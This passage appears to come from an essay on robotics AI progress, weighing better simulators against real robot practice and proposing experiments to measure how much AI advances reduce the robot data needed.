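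AI researchers could improve this balance by building better simulators. *SEAR* describes a system called SimEX, in which a coding agent already builds and corrects its own simulator, and its tests included a real two-armed robot. Reed's worry that nobody could tell whether a simulation matched reality is weaker here, because a robot can repeat a simulated movement and its cameras can record the difference. A few hundred well-chosen checks might replace many thousands of practice attempts. Better simulators seem the most plausible way to raise k soon, especially for rigid objects, because they don't require inventing a learner as efficient as a person.

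### Measurements that would decide it

The *SEAR* tasks offer a simple way to track k. Each new generation of AI models could practise the same physical tasks until its programs reached, say, 90 percent on scenes that somebody else had set up. Researchers would count only the hours the robot spent moving, excluding thinking time. If those hours fell by half with each generation, better AI would be replacing robot data. If only the thinking time fell, AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the robots. The tasks should include cloth, liquids and tight-fitting parts, and each model would need several practice runs because the result of a single run could be luck.

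Researchers could do a similar count for simulation by training one policy entirely on real attempts and another in simulation, then comparing how many real attempts each needed to reach the same success rate. The simulation total would include every real attempt used to build and correct the simulator. To test the value of touch data, they could record the same workers with head cameras alone and with force-sensing gloves, then measure how much robot practice each set of recordings saved.

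Testing Forethought's central claim would require a different experiment. AI agents would develop a learning method using only digital tasks. Researchers would then freeze the method and compare it on robots with the best existing one, giving both the same pretraining data and the same robot. Suppose the new method needed a tenth as much data on unfamiliar digital tasks. If it also needed a tenth as much on robots, a project that spends half its time collecting data could run 10 times faster, provided the rest of the work also sped up tenfold. If it needed nine-tenths as much robot data, the project would run only twice as fast, even with the same speedup elsewhere.
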